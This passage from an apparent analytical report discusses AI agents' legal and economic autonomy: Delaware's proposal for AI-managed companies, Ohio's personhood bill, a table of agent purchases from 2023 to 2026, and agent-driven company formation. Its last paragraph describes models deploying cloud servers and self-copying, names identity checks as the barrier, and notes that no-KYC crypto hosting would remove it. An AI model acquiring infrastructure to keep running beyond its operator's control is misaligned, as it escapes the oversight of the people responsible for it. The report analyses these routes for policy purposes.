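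The proposal would still require each company to have one human or corporate member. If two such companies could each be the other's only member, no human would own either of them, which is a variation on Bayern's idea. A legislature that wanted a human to ultimately own each company would have to rule this out.

Stan points out a conflict of interest, because the official who would run the scheme wrote the proposal with the founder of a firm building it. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that the state would supervise the companies in a trial but exempt many of the records they submit from its freedom of information law. Outsiders would then find it hard to learn how often people had to step in, which is already the hardest thing to establish in most of these cases. As of 19 November, nobody had introduced the draft bill in the state's legislature.

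Delaware's proposal could still become influential, because nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered in the state. Quinn adds that several states already recognise companies governed through blockchain software, but that the proposal is unusual in naming AI agents as managers.

Ohio may instead deny legal personhood to AI systems, under House Bill 469. A critic argues in *open letter to ohio house reps*, posted on the forum LessWrong, that this could leave victims with nobody to sue. If someone deployed a harmful agent anonymously, or died while it was still running, the courts would have no human to hold responsible and could not treat the agent as a legal person.

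The argument for treating an agent as a legal person is stronger when its deployer is anonymous than when the deployer is dead, because a dead deployer's estate can often be sued. Even when the deployer is anonymous, personhood would help victims only if a court could reach the agent's money. If the key to that money is kept in protected hardware, a judgment against the agent might be impossible to collect. Requiring every agent to have an insured human sponsor would help victims more, although anonymous deployers would presumably ignore the requirement.

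### What agents have bought

Agents have bought a good many things since 2023, but people had usually prepared the way.

| Purchase | Source of the money | What a person did |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 hired an odd-job worker (2023) | The researchers' debit card | Supplied the account, and clicked and typed |
| Truth Terminal got an image generator (2024) | Andreessen's grant | Sold it the tool and ran the bot |
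| Claudius restocked its shop (2025) | The shop's funds | Approved each purchase and paid the suppliers |
| The shop manager Luna ordered tinned seafood (2026) | A company card | Opened the accounts, but did not approve the order |
| Agents bought data through x402 (2025–26) | Stablecoin wallets | Often no more than funding the wallet |

In the earlier cases, a person took part in the purchase itself. By 2026, people more often acted only once, at the start, by opening an account or funding a wallet. The agent could then make as many purchases as the balance allowed. This fits the moving-limits view. It also makes the initial decision to give an agent access more important, because it may be the only decision a person makes.

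Forming a company can leave very little for a person to do. On 30 April 2026, the day before Manfred's company appeared, the business services firm doola (2026) announced a tool that lets people set up a Wyoming LLC while talking to Claude. The agent collects the details and sends them to doola, and the founder then gets a link and completes the payment. Software could easily make the payment too, but as long as a person does it, someone has to decide at least once whether the company should exist.

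A server is the most important purchase for an agent that is to keep running after its operator is gone. Allen and colleagues cite tests in which models could deploy servers from cloud companies and write programs that copy themselves, but could not complete the whole process. Identity checks were particularly difficult for them. A hosting company that accepted cryptocurrency without checking identity would remove that obstacle, but it could still shut down the server.
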